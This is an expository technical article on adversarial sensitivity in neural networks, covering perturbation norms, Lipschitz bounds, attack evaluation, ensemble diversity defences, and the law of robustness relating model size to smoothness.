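# Model size, distributed representations and sensitivity to adversarial perturbations

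## What adversarial sensitivity is and how it is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, limited in size and chosen to alter the model's output without changing the correct answer. Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the outputs of the layer below, multiplied by weights learned in training, and passes on a simple function of the sum. An image classifier of this kind takes in pixel brightness values and returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Researchers call an altered image an adversarial example if it looks the same to a person but the classifier gets it wrong. They disagree about whether larger networks are more or less prone to such errors, and about whether spreading evidence over many units helps or hurts.

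The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. AlexNet labelled several altered photographs "ostrich", although the typical change to a pixel was under 1% of the brightness range. The search succeeded on every image they tried, and many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to make such images in a single step. In their best-known example, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the network GoogLeNet labels a panda as a gibbon after every pixel value changes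 by 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. They argued that the cause was mainly the linear behaviour of networks, since a plain weighted sum already has the problem, whereas earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity.

### Budgets and the linear case

A perturbation budget limits the size of the attacker's change to the input. It consists of a number and a norm, which is a way of measuring size. The perturbation δ is a list of changes δ₁, δ₂, …, one for each input coordinate. An L2 budget of ε limits the Euclidean length of δ, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), to at most ε. An L-infinity budget of ε lets the attacker change every coordinate by up to ε. An L0 budget of k lets the attacker change at most k coordinates, by any amount the input format allows.

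Budget sizes measured in different norms are not directly comparable. CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 coordinates per image, and its usual L-infinity budget is 8/255 of the brightness range. An attacker who changes every coordinate by that full amount makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74.

Adversarial sensitivity is the largest change in a model's output that a perturbation within the budget can cause. For a linear score, s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, one can work it out exactly, because the perturbation changes the score by w·δ. Under an L2 budget, w·δ equals ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ cos θ, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length (the L2 norm) of w and θ is the angle between w and δ. The attacker does best by pointing δ along w, which makes the cosine 1:

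largest change under an L2 budget = ε‖w‖₂

Under an L-infinity budget the attacker can treat each coordinate separately. Moving coordinate i by ε, upwards if wᵢ is positive and downwards if it is negative, adds ε|wᵢ| to the score. The sum of the absolute weights is the L1 norm of w, so:

largest change under an L-infinity budget = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁

With an L0 budget the attacker goes for the k coordinates with the largest weights and pushes each as far as it will go.

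Suppose a score has 3,072 weights of 0.01 each. Their L2 norm is 0.55 and their L1 norm is 30.7. A second score has a weight of 0.55 on one coordinate and zero on the others, so both of its norms are 0.55. The two scores are equally sensitive under an L2 budget, but under an L-infinity budget the first is 55 times as sensitive. Some of the disagreement about distributed representations comes from this difference between the two budgets.

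A nonlinear network behaves almost linearly over a short enough distance. The weights of this local approximation are the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each coordinate moves. The two formulas then hold approximately with the gradient in place of w. When the network outputs several scores, their gradients form the rows of the Jacobian matrix. The approximation gets worse as the budget grows and the function curves away from it.

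The Lipschitz constant avoids the approximation but describes only the worst case. It is the maximum rate at which the output can change as the input changes. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) express it as the largest gradient norm in the region considered, using the L2 norm for L2 budgets and the L1 norm for L-infinity budgets. If the region is only the neighbourhood of one input, it is called a local Lipschitz constant. The exact constant usually can't be computed for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues bounded it by multiplying together a bound for each layer. Their bounds for AlexNet's eight layers of weights range from 2.75 to 11, and the product is close to 800,000. They pointed out that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist.

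### Slope and margin together

Whether an attack succeeds depends on how steep the function is and on the margin, which is the amount by which the score for the chosen answer exceeds that of the nearest rival. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) divides each rival class's score gap by that gap's Lipschitz constant. The smallest quotient is a distance within which no perturbation can change the answer. A cruder version uses one constant L for the whole network. Under an L-infinity budget, the safe distance in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) is the margin divided by 2L, since the leading score may fall while the rival's rises. This kind of quotient is still the core of the formal guarantees in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review.

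So a larger network can be steeper and still harder to fool. Treating the slope of the score gap as constant:

- A small network has a margin of 1 and a slope of 4, so a change of length 1/4 flips its answer.
- A large network has a margin of 6 and a slope of 12, so the attacker needs a change of length 1/2.

The large network is three times as steep as the small one, yet changing its answer takes a perturbation twice as large. With a slope of 2 and a margin of 0.3, it would have been flatter than the small network but easier to fool, since a perturbation of 0.15 would have been enough. Slopes can be compared between networks only if the scale of their scores is taken into account, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes it ten times as steep without changing any of its answers.

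A single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space can also make a very good classifier look bad. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between them, and its global constant would reflect only the transitions, as *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) points out. Local constants avoid this problem.

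### What studies count

Studies of network size use several measures of sensitivity, which can give conflicting results. Lipschitz constants and gradient or Jacobian norms measure only slope. Robust accuracy is the share of test examples a model classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget, so it reflects slope, margin and ordinary accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the wrong output, usually counted only over examples the model got right before the attack.

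Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank two models in opposite orders. If a model is right on 95% of clean images and 57% of attacked ones, the attack's success rate is 40%. If another is right on 70% and 49%, the success rate is only 30%, but the model is less accurate under attack. Wu and colleagues note that a robust example must be both correct and stable, meaning that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer. An untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable but not accurate. In their experiments, wider networks gained accuracy and lost stability, which robust accuracy alone would not have shown.

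Random noise is a poor substitute for any of these. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the effects of changing different coordinates mostly cancel. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that when the boundary between classes is not too curved, noise must be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the label, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that factor is about 55. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen the gap on handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

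A network's tolerance of random noise gives some information about its adversarial sensitivity. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculated that if a linear classifier misclassifies a CIFAR-10-sized image 1% of the time when noise of typical length 5.54 is added, it must make an error at distance 0.23 from that image. The networks they tested came close to this relation, but it shifted with training. Adding noise to the training images improved noise tolerance more than training against attacks did, while training against attacks increased the distance to the nearest error more. Ranking networks by noise tolerance can therefore mislead about their adversarial sensitivity when their training methods differ.

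The same caution applies to natural corruptions such as blur. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models and found that the attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. The attacks included corruptions, masks and changes of style, with no limit on how much an image could change, and did not use the models' gradients. The result is good evidence that larger models are more robust to degraded images, but the study did not measure worst-case sensitivity.

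### Attacks, weak attacks and training against them

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as a benchmark. Under an L-infinity budget, it works as follows.

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, the number that measures how wrong the network's output is, with respect to the input.
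3. Move every coordinate by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If any coordinate has strayed outside the budget, pull it back to the edge (this is the projection).
5. Repeat from step 2, and then check whether the network's answer is wrong.

A single step the size of the whole budget is the fast gradient sign method, the quick attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

An attack can only show that a harmful perturbation exists. When it fails, either the network is robust or the search was poor. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and weak attacks overestimate it more. On one CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 56.1% with the one-step attack, 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

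*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven appeared strong because their gradients misled the attacker. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. One cause it identified is that when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant lets the attack work again without changing any decision. If larger networks tend to produce more extreme scores, they could therefore appear more robust than they are.

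Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning, and it has become a common standard. Adding other attacks can still lower a model's score. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists one CIFAR-10 model that scored 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% with added attacks built on a related model. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs a reduced version of AutoAttack that uses a quarter of the test images, takes 40 steps instead of 100 and omits one of the attacks.

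Adversarial training attacks the current network before each weight update, then adjusts the weights to do better on the attacked images. Formally, the goal is to find weights that minimise the average, over the training examples, of the maximum loss within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step attack, which takes little computation, and reduced a digit classifier's error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, networks trained on one-step attacks had no resistance to iterated attacks, so they trained with seven steps instead. This requires seven extra gradient computations for every weight update. The gains are large. On RobustBench, an ordinarily trained network classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.0% under attack at the 8/255 budget, while the leading entry gets 93.68% and 73.71%.

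### What "larger" and "distributed" mean

People use the word "larger" loosely, to mean greater width (the number of units per layer), depth (the number of layers) or parameter count (the number of trained weights). Doubling the width of two neighbouring fully connected layers quadruples the weights between them, whereas doubling the depth only about doubles the total. Training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, rises with size, but also with the number of examples and attack steps. The ordinary network on the leaderboard has 28 layers and a width factor of 10. The leading one has 94 layers and a width factor of 16, and it was trained against attacks with 300 million extra synthetic images. Because the two networks differ in training as well as size, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

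"Distributed" can mean two things. The first is redundancy, where many units carry the same feature, so the others still hold the information if one unit is lost. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of fur. The second is superposition, where many features share few units. A layer with n units has n dimensions, so if it represents more than n features, their directions cannot all be at right angles. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image network that reads 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions. Reading one feature then also picks up a trace of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. If two directions of unit length overlap by 0.2, activating one at strength 5 produces a false activation of 1 on the other, which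 is called interference.

Looking at single units will not show whether a network has redundancy or superposition. Szegedy and colleagues found that images which strongly excite a random combination of units share a theme as clearly as images which excite one unit. They concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole, but their finding is consistent with both explanations.

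Four views connect size and distribution to adversarial sensitivity:

- Redundancy dilutes a perturbation: if many units carry the same evidence and the network averages them, an attacker with a limited budget can shift each only slightly.
- A smooth fit needs many parameters: a network with too few can match its training data only by being steep somewhere.
- Pooling many features makes a network fragile: Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that a classifier which adds up many weak clues is open to an attacker who nudges all of them at once.
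- Packing features into too few dimensions makes a network fragile: where directions overlap, a change to one feature leaks into others, and an attacker can add up the leaks.

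## The view that redundancy dilutes a perturbation

The argument for dilution starts from the fact that the mean of many measurements is more reliable than one measurement. If a larger network has more units carrying the same evidence, each unit matters less to the answer, so the network should be less sensitive to perturbation. This argument holds only for some perturbation budgets and some kinds of redundancy. A small example shows which ones.

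### Averaging over inputs

Suppose 100 inputs each carry the same signal, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. One model averages all 100, so each of its weights is 0.01. Another model uses a single input with a weight of 1. Both output +1 or −1 on clean inputs, so their margins are equal and any difference in robustness comes from their slopes.

| The attacker's change | Shift in the single-input model | Shift in the averaging model |
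|---|---|---|
| Total Euclidean length 1 (L2) | 1 | 0.1 |
| One coordinate, by 1 (L0) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Every coordinate, by up to 0.1 (L-infinity) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the L2 budget, the averaging model is ten times less sensitive because 100 weights of 0.01 have an L2 norm of 0.1. The attacker's best option is to move every input by 0.1. Under the L0 budget, the model is 100 times less sensitive, but averaging divides the effect of each corrupted input without capping it. If the input format allowed a value of −1,000, one corrupted input could still determine the answer. If inputs must stay between −1 and +1, the attacker must flip 50 of the 100 to reduce the average to zero.

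Redundancy gives no gain under an L-infinity budget. The attacker can move every input by 0.1 however many inputs there are, so the total perturbation can grow in proportion to the redundancy. By contrast, independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each input leaves noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1 in the average. A test with random noise would therefore show a tenfold improvement where an L-infinity attack shows none.

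The L2 gain arises because copying the signal moves the classes further apart while the budget stays at 1. With one input the two classes lie 2 apart, and with 100 copies they lie √(100 × 2²) = 20 apart. The attacker has to cover half the distance in either case. If each copy is only a tenth as strong, the classes are 2 apart again. The averaging model then needs weights of 0.1 to produce the same outputs, which brings its L2 norm back to 1 and removes the advantage. Its L1 norm is now 10, so under an L-infinity budget it is ten times as sensitive as the single-input model. Tsipras and colleagues' argument about many weak clues starts from this result.

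Image resolution is a practical example. Replacing each pixel with a block of four identical pixels doubles the L2 distance between any two images. For a given pattern of changes, an attacker with a fixed L2 budget can then change each pixel only half as much, but an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows the same change per pixel as before.

### Averaging over units

Inside a network the attacker cannot touch the units directly. The attacker changes the input and the units respond, so what matters is whether they respond to the same changes. Take M parts whose outputs the model averages. They could be units in a layer, or whole networks in an ensemble, which is a set of models that answer jointly. Suppose each part's input gradient has length g and each pair of gradients has cosine c. The squared length of their sum contains M terms equal to g² and M(M−1) terms equal to cg². Dividing by M² and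 taking the square root gives:

gradient length of the average = g·√((1 + (M−1)c)/M)

For 100 parts this is 0.10g when the gradients are perpendicular (c = 0), 0.33g when c = 0.1 and 0.71g when c = 0.5. A little alignment therefore removes most of the benefit of size. At c = 0.1, ten parts reduce the gradient to 0.44g, and adding more can't reduce it below √0.1 times g, or 0.32g.

If all the parts depend on the input in the same way, c is 1 and the average is exactly as steep as each part, so redundant units of this kind do not dilute a perturbation. This is a problem for the view, since the most obvious way for units to be redundant is to respond alike. Dilution requires units that give the same answer but are sensitive to different small changes in the input. The averaging example met this condition because each part depended on a different one of the 100 inputs.

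Suppose each gradient is the sum of a component of length a that all the parts share and a private component of length b that is perpendicular to all the other components. The cosine between any two gradients is then a²/(a² + b²). Averaging over the M parts shrinks the private components by a factor of √M and leaves the shared one at full length. If the shared component follows the real difference between the classes, the model should stay sensitive to it, because a large enough move along it would change the correct answer. But if all the parts have learned the same misleading regularity from their training data, averaging preserves the sensitivity to that as well.

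The formula applies to L2 budgets. Under an L-infinity budget, perpendicular gradients are not enough to reduce sensitivity. Parts that depend on separate inputs have perpendicular gradients, but the L1 norm of their average gradient equals the average of their L1 norms, which is why the last row of the table shows no gain. The L1 norm falls only if parts depend on the same inputs and their gradients have opposite signs on some of them. If the signs are unrelated, the contributions to each coordinate mostly cancel, and the L1 norm also falls by a factor of roughly √M.

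### Ensembles trained to disagree

Ensembles are a convenient test of the idea because researchers can train the members separately and compare their gradients. In *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, Adam and Speciel (2020) proposed measuring how well the members compensate for each other's weaknesses by the share of directions in input space that lower every member's score for the correct class at once. This share is one half for several copies of one model. Adam and Speciel expected independently trained models to have roughly perpendicular gradients, in which case each added member would halve the share, leaving one eighth for three members.

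The one-in-eight chance applies to a randomly chosen direction, but an attacker needs only one direction that works. When M gradients are perpendicular, moving against their sum lowers every member's score, at 1/√M of the rate at which the attacker could lower a single member's score, or 58% for three members. A direction that lowers every score exists unless the gradients can cancel, as three of equal length do when they lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Adam and Speciel trained ensembles of three models on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, and those with a smaller share of harmful directions tended to have fewer successful attacks against them. At larger budgets, though, projected gradient descent often succeeded whether or not they had trained the members to have gradients that point in different directions. They also counted an attack as successful only if all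 three members gave the same wrong answer, which is harder to achieve than misleading an average or a majority vote.

Trained networks are far from independent. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) combined five ResNet-20s, small 20-layer image networks, into an ensemble that classified 88.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. They then computed attacks on a second ensemble of the same design, trained on the same data, and applied them to the first. A ten-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 left the first ensemble with 8.6% accuracy. Attacks would be very unlikely to transfer this well between networks with unrelated gradients.

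As a remedy, they added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the cosine between each pair of members' gradients. As intended, the largest cosine between any two members tended to be lower in all three network designs they plotted. Accuracy under the ten-step attack rose from 8.6% to 67.7%, while clean accuracy fell to 84.0%. Against a variant of the attack that builds up momentum, accuracy rose from 10.2% to 50.0%. At a budget of 0.09, the ensemble's accuracy against the momentum variant was 11.7% with the penalty and 6.3% without it.

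All of these attacks came from a substitute model. The experiments show that the penalty makes attacks harder to transfer between models, which matters when the attacker has no access to the target. They do not measure worst-case adversarial sensitivity, which requires attacks that follow the gradient of the defended ensemble itself.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, did run attacks with full access. Their training method acts on the members' predictions rather than their gradients. It encourages the members to agree on the correct class but spread the remaining probability over different wrong classes. The idea is that an attack that pushes one member towards "cat" will push another towards a different class. With three ResNet-20s and an L-infinity budget of 0.01, accuracy under ten steps of projected gradient descent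 rose from 23.4% to 48.4%. The ensemble's error on clean images fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each member became less accurate on its own.

Pang and colleagues also reported results for five-member ensembles. Without diversity training, the larger ensemble scored 37.4% under the same attack and the smaller one scored 23.4%, as expected if redundancy dilutes a perturbation. With diversity training, the larger ensemble scored lower than the smaller one, at 44.2% against 48.4%.

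Neither pattern means much, because the attack was too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) retested the three-member ensemble using the released weights:

- Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%.
- Running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and three attempts per image cut it to 7%.
- A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works its way back towards the original along the boundary between classes, brought it to 5%, and after a few repeats to 0%.

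The same paper reports attacks on two other ensembles. One applied the redundancy argument almost literally. Its members each learned a different two-way split of the ten classes, and the ensemble chose the class whose pattern of answers best matched theirs, as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a garbled transmission. Its accuracy had been reported as 57% at a budget of 0.031, but the retest found under 5%. Such codes can correct only a limited number of errors, and because all the classifiers read the same image, one perturbation can cause errors in many of them at once. The other ensemble took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different precisions. An attack on the average of the three networks' probabilities reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5%.

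Much of the later work concerns transfer. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that for linear models, how well an attack transfers depends directly on how similar the models are. For smooth networks, *TRS* (2021) proves a lower bound on the probability of transfer that rises with the similarity of the models' loss gradients. The bound is looser when gradients change quickly from point to point, so low cosine similarity between gradients at the original image may be a poor guide to the gradients a few attack steps away. *TRS* therefore trains for smoothness as well as for dissimilar gradients. According to *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), *DVERGE* (2020) alters images so that one ensemble member detects the features of a different image, and trains the other members to give the altered images their original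 labels.

These methods do reduce transfer. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that in ensembles of three ResNet-20s trained with *DVERGE*, with *TRS* and with Pang and colleagues' method, attacks on one member often failed against the others, though no member resisted attacks on itself. *DRIFT* (2025), which trains a set of input filters to have diverging gradients, reports high accuracy when the attacker designs the attack using one filter and the defender uses another. In that test the attacker does not target all the filters at once.

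The gradient formula suggests why better diversity training could not have made the stronger claim true. Even with perpendicular gradients, three members reduce the slope by a factor of only 1.7, and five by 2.2. A budget of 0.01 was already enough to make the ordinary networks in these studies misclassify most images, so a defence at 0.03 would need a much larger reduction. Reducing the slope tenfold would take 100 members with perpendicular gradients, or gradients that cancel each other.

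### When the model has to learn the average

The model in the averaging example already had the right weights, but a network has to learn its weights from a limited number of examples. An attacker can exploit the errors in the learned weights even if the true signal never changes. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) works out the consequences for linear predictors and illustrates them with a set of noisy sensors.

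Each of m sensors measures the same quantity Y, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Each reading is Y multiplied by that sensor's response, plus independent noise of variance σ². The responses may differ in size and sign, and their squares add up to m. Someone who knew the responses could weight each reading accordingly and estimate Y with a mean squared error of σ²/m, so the optimistic argument about redundancy would hold.

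Now suppose the learner does not know the responses and has one set of reference readings, taken when Y was 1. A natural method is to multiply each new reading by the same sensor's reference reading and average the products. Each weight is then the true response plus the noise in the reference reading. This noise is unrelated to the noise in the new reading, so their products mostly cancel in the average, and the mean squared error is (2σ² + σ⁴)/m. With 10,000 sensors and σ² = 4, the error is only 0.0024.

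But the old noise is still in the weights. It forms what Ranade and Sahai call the nuisance residue, the component of the weight vector unrelated to the signal. Here the residue is about σ times as long as the useful component, so twice as long when σ² = 4, and adding sensors does not change that ratio. Fresh noise is nearly perpendicular to the residue and typically moves the output by about σ²/√m, or 0.04. An adversary can align the perturbation with the residue by moving each sensor in proportion to its old noise, so that the products of perturbation and old noise all have the same sign. If the sensors move by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation on average, the output moves by 0.4, ten times as much as under ordinary noise.

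The reference readings act as an adversarial input of the same kind, though nobody designed them to. When the predictor receives its own reference readings as input, each sensor's noise is multiplied by itself, so the output is about 1 + σ² = 5 instead of the correct 1.

### Two sample thresholds

Ranade and Sahai's general result covers n training examples. They rotate the coordinates so that the signal lies along one direction, which has variance γ, and the other d directions contain only noise of variance 1. For the sensors, d = m − 1 and γ = 1 + m/σ². They assume that γ > 1, that n ≤ d, and that the noise components of the training examples are exactly perpendicular and equally long, which is nearly true of random vectors in many dimensions. The predictor is a weighted sum of the training examples, as it would be after gradient training that starts from zero.

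Let r be the predictor's response to the signal, with r = 1 the correct scale. To reach a given r, the predictor has to add up training examples, and their noise comes along with them. The noise adds up least when all the examples have equal weight, which gives:

squared length of the residue ≥ dr²/(γ²n)

A random test input is as likely to point one way along the residue as the other, so it picks up only the average squared effect, and the test error is (r − 1)² plus the squared length of the residue. The adversary may move the input in any direction that leaves the signal alone, up to a Euclidean length of δ√d. This makes δ the typical change per coordinate, in units of the noise's standard deviation. The best direction is along the residue:

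largest change in output = δ√d × (length of the residue) ≥ δrd/(γ√n)

Each expression implies a number of training examples. If τ is the largest output change one is willing to accept, then up to constant factors:

- low test error needs n of about d/γ²
- low adversarial sensitivity needs n of about δ²d²/(γ²τ²)

The ratio between them is δ²d/τ², which grows with the number of dimensions. So a predictor can do very well on random test inputs with far less data than it needs to resist an adversary.

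Ranade and Sahai state these thresholds for general d and γ, and applying them to the sensors is a further inference. With many sensors, d is close to m and γ is close to m/σ², so the threshold for low test error becomes σ⁴/m and the threshold for low sensitivity becomes δ²σ⁴/τ². The second threshold does not depend on the number of sensors, so adding sensors makes it easier to predict well on ordinary inputs but no easier to achieve low adversarial sensitivity.

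The exact formulas show the same pattern at finite sizes. The table uses σ² = 100, a target test error of 0.1 (a predictor that always outputs zero has an error of 1), δ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2. The sensitivity column is for a predictor with r = 1.

| Sensors | Examples for low test error | Examples for low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 34 | 2,310 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 2,451 |
| 40,000 | 3 | 2,488 |

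Every entry satisfies the model's assumptions, since γ is at least 26 and there are always fewer examples than noise directions. When the noise level is fixed and there are few sensors, the sensitivity threshold can exceed d, and the model then no longer applies.

As in the averaging example, the conclusion depends on the perturbation budget. The radius δ√d lets the adversary change every sensor by a typical amount, however many there are. Ranade and Sahai note that a fixed Euclidean radius would shift the thresholds by powers of d. For the sensors, a fixed radius R gives a sensitivity threshold of about R²σ⁴/(mτ²), which falls as sensors are added. Redundancy again helps only when the adversary's total change is fixed.

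Training to fit the examples exactly does not avoid the problem. When the exact fit is trained on one set of reference readings, its prediction on fresh readings approaches Y/(1 + σ²) as the number of sensors grows, so with σ² = 4 it predicts a fifth of the correct value. It is less sensitive to perturbations than the averaging method because it responds less to everything, including the signal. Relative to the size of its output, it is just as sensitive.

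The same bound applies to ensembles in this model. If several predictors learn from the same n examples, their average is still a weighted sum of those examples, so its residue can't fall below the bound, however many predictors there are. If each of K predictors learns from its own share of the data, their residues are perpendicular, and averaging shrinks them by a factor of √K. But each residue is √K times longer to begin with, because each predictor learns from only n/K examples, so the ensemble's residue is as long as that of a single predictor trained on all the data.

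## The view that a smooth fit needs many parameters

The dilution argument compares models that already give the same answers. Size may matter earlier, when a network is fitting its training data. A function that must pass through many points has to bend between them, and one with few adjustable weights may have to bend sharply. The law of robustness formalizes this idea as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Its main form uses Euclidean distance, so it applies to L2 budgets.

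### The conjecture for two-layer networks

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered networks with a single hidden layer of k units. They drew n inputs at random from a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and gave each a random label of +1 or −1. In many dimensions, such points almost always lie more than distance 1 apart, so some gentle function fits them all. The conjecture is that a small network cannot represent one. With high probability, any network that fits the data has

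Lipschitz constant ≥ c√(n/k)

where c is a fixed positive number. About n/d units are enough to reproduce the labels, and at that size the bound is of order √d. Keeping the slope constant takes about n units, or one per example. A smooth fit would therefore need a network d times as large as a mere fit does.

The large network has one unit per training input. The unit for xᵢ computes 10·max(0, xᵢ·x − 0.9), which equals 1 at xᵢ and 0 at the other training inputs. Multiplying each unit's output by the label of its training input and adding the results fits the data with a slope of at most 10. A single linear unit can also fit n examples if n is a small enough fraction of d, with a slope of at most √(2n).

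Bubeck and colleagues also conjectured that networks can achieve every trade-off between these extremes, but their construction for intermediate sizes has a slope of about n/k instead of √(n/k). When they trained networks on random data with k = n, the largest gradient they found stayed roughly constant as d grew. With k = 10n/d, it grew roughly in proportion to √d.

### The general theorem and its assumptions

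Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any model with p adjustable parameters, including deep networks. If the model fits n examples in d dimensions below the noise level, then with high probability

Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ)√(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms

Here σ² is the noise level (the average variance of the label given the input), and ε is how far the mean squared training error falls below σ². A two-layer network has about kd parameters, so the formula reduces to √(n/k) for a fixed noise level. The theorem makes three assumptions.

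The variance of the label noise, σ², must be above zero. Without noise, the labels could follow a smooth rule that a small model can represent, and no lower bound on model size would hold.

Isoperimetry is the condition that any function with Lipschitz constant L must be nearly constant over most of the data. Precisely, the probability that f(x) differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere or cube satisfy this condition. The theorem also allows mixtures of a limited number of such distributions, so a smooth function may take different values on different components but must be nearly constant over most of each one. Isoperimetry remains an assumption for photographs.

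The law applies only to models whose weights are no larger than some polynomial in n and d. The proof relies on counting the distinguishable functions a model can represent, and unlimited weights would make that count infinite. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law.

For two layers, the last assumption is largely unnecessary. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for networks whose units compute piecewise-linear functions such as max(0, t). Each unit puts a kink in the function along a flat surface, and kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel. The slope of an L-Lipschitz function can jump by at most 2L at a kink, so one can rewrite the network with bounded weights, however large the original ones were. The proof does not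 carry over to smooth activations.

The role of depth is less clear. Bubeck and Sellke's bound for networks with D layers is √(nd/(Dp)), but the D nearly disappears if the product of the layers' slope bounds stays polynomial in size. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) derives a lower bound that falls exponentially as layers are added. A weaker lower bound does not rule out small, deep, smooth networks, but it does not show that any exist.

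### Why the theorem holds

Suppose a function f with Lipschitz constant L is chosen before the data are seen and must fit random labels of ±1 exactly. If the mean of f is zero or below, f must rise at least 1 above its mean on every example labelled +1, and isoperimetry makes each such rise improbable. If the mean is positive, f must fall at least 1 below it on every example labelled −1, which is improbable for the same reason. About half of the n examples have each label, so the probability that f fits all of them is roughly exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

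If a model can represent N functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²). A fit is therefore very unlikely unless log N is at least about nd/L². With p bounded parameters, each adjustable to limited precision, log N is about p times a logarithm. Substituting this gives L ≥ √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor.

Suppose n = 50,000, d = 3,000, L = 10 and c = 1. The probability of a large enough rise on one example is at most 2exp(−15), or about 6 in 10 million. The probability of this happening on 25,000 examples together is about 1 in 10^155,000, so the model would need roughly 10^155,000 functions to have a reasonable chance.

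The full proof covers approximate fits. To fit the data below the noise level, a model must produce outputs that correlate with the noise in the labels. The mean of f contributes almost nothing to this correlation because the noise averages out, so the correlation must come from the fluctuations of f around its mean, whose typical size is at most about L/√d.

### What the bound predicts

A dataset with n = 50,000 and d = 3,000 is about the size of CIFAR-10. Rescale the inputs to a typical length of 1 and set ε/σ to 1, as for completely random labels. The simple formula then gives:

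| Parameters | Lower bound √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1 million | 12 |
| 10 million | 3.9 |
| 150 million | 1 |

A function with a slope of 55 can go from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.036, whereas two random inputs are about 1.4 apart.

These figures show how the bound scales and are not thresholds. In the example with L = 10, a model would need only about 52,000 parameters, each with 1,000 distinguishable settings, to represent 10^155,000 functions, whereas the simple formula gives 1.5 million. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version with every constant written out, though the constants are not optimized. At 50,000 parameters, the strongest guarantee it gives is that the Lipschitz constant is at least about 0.05.

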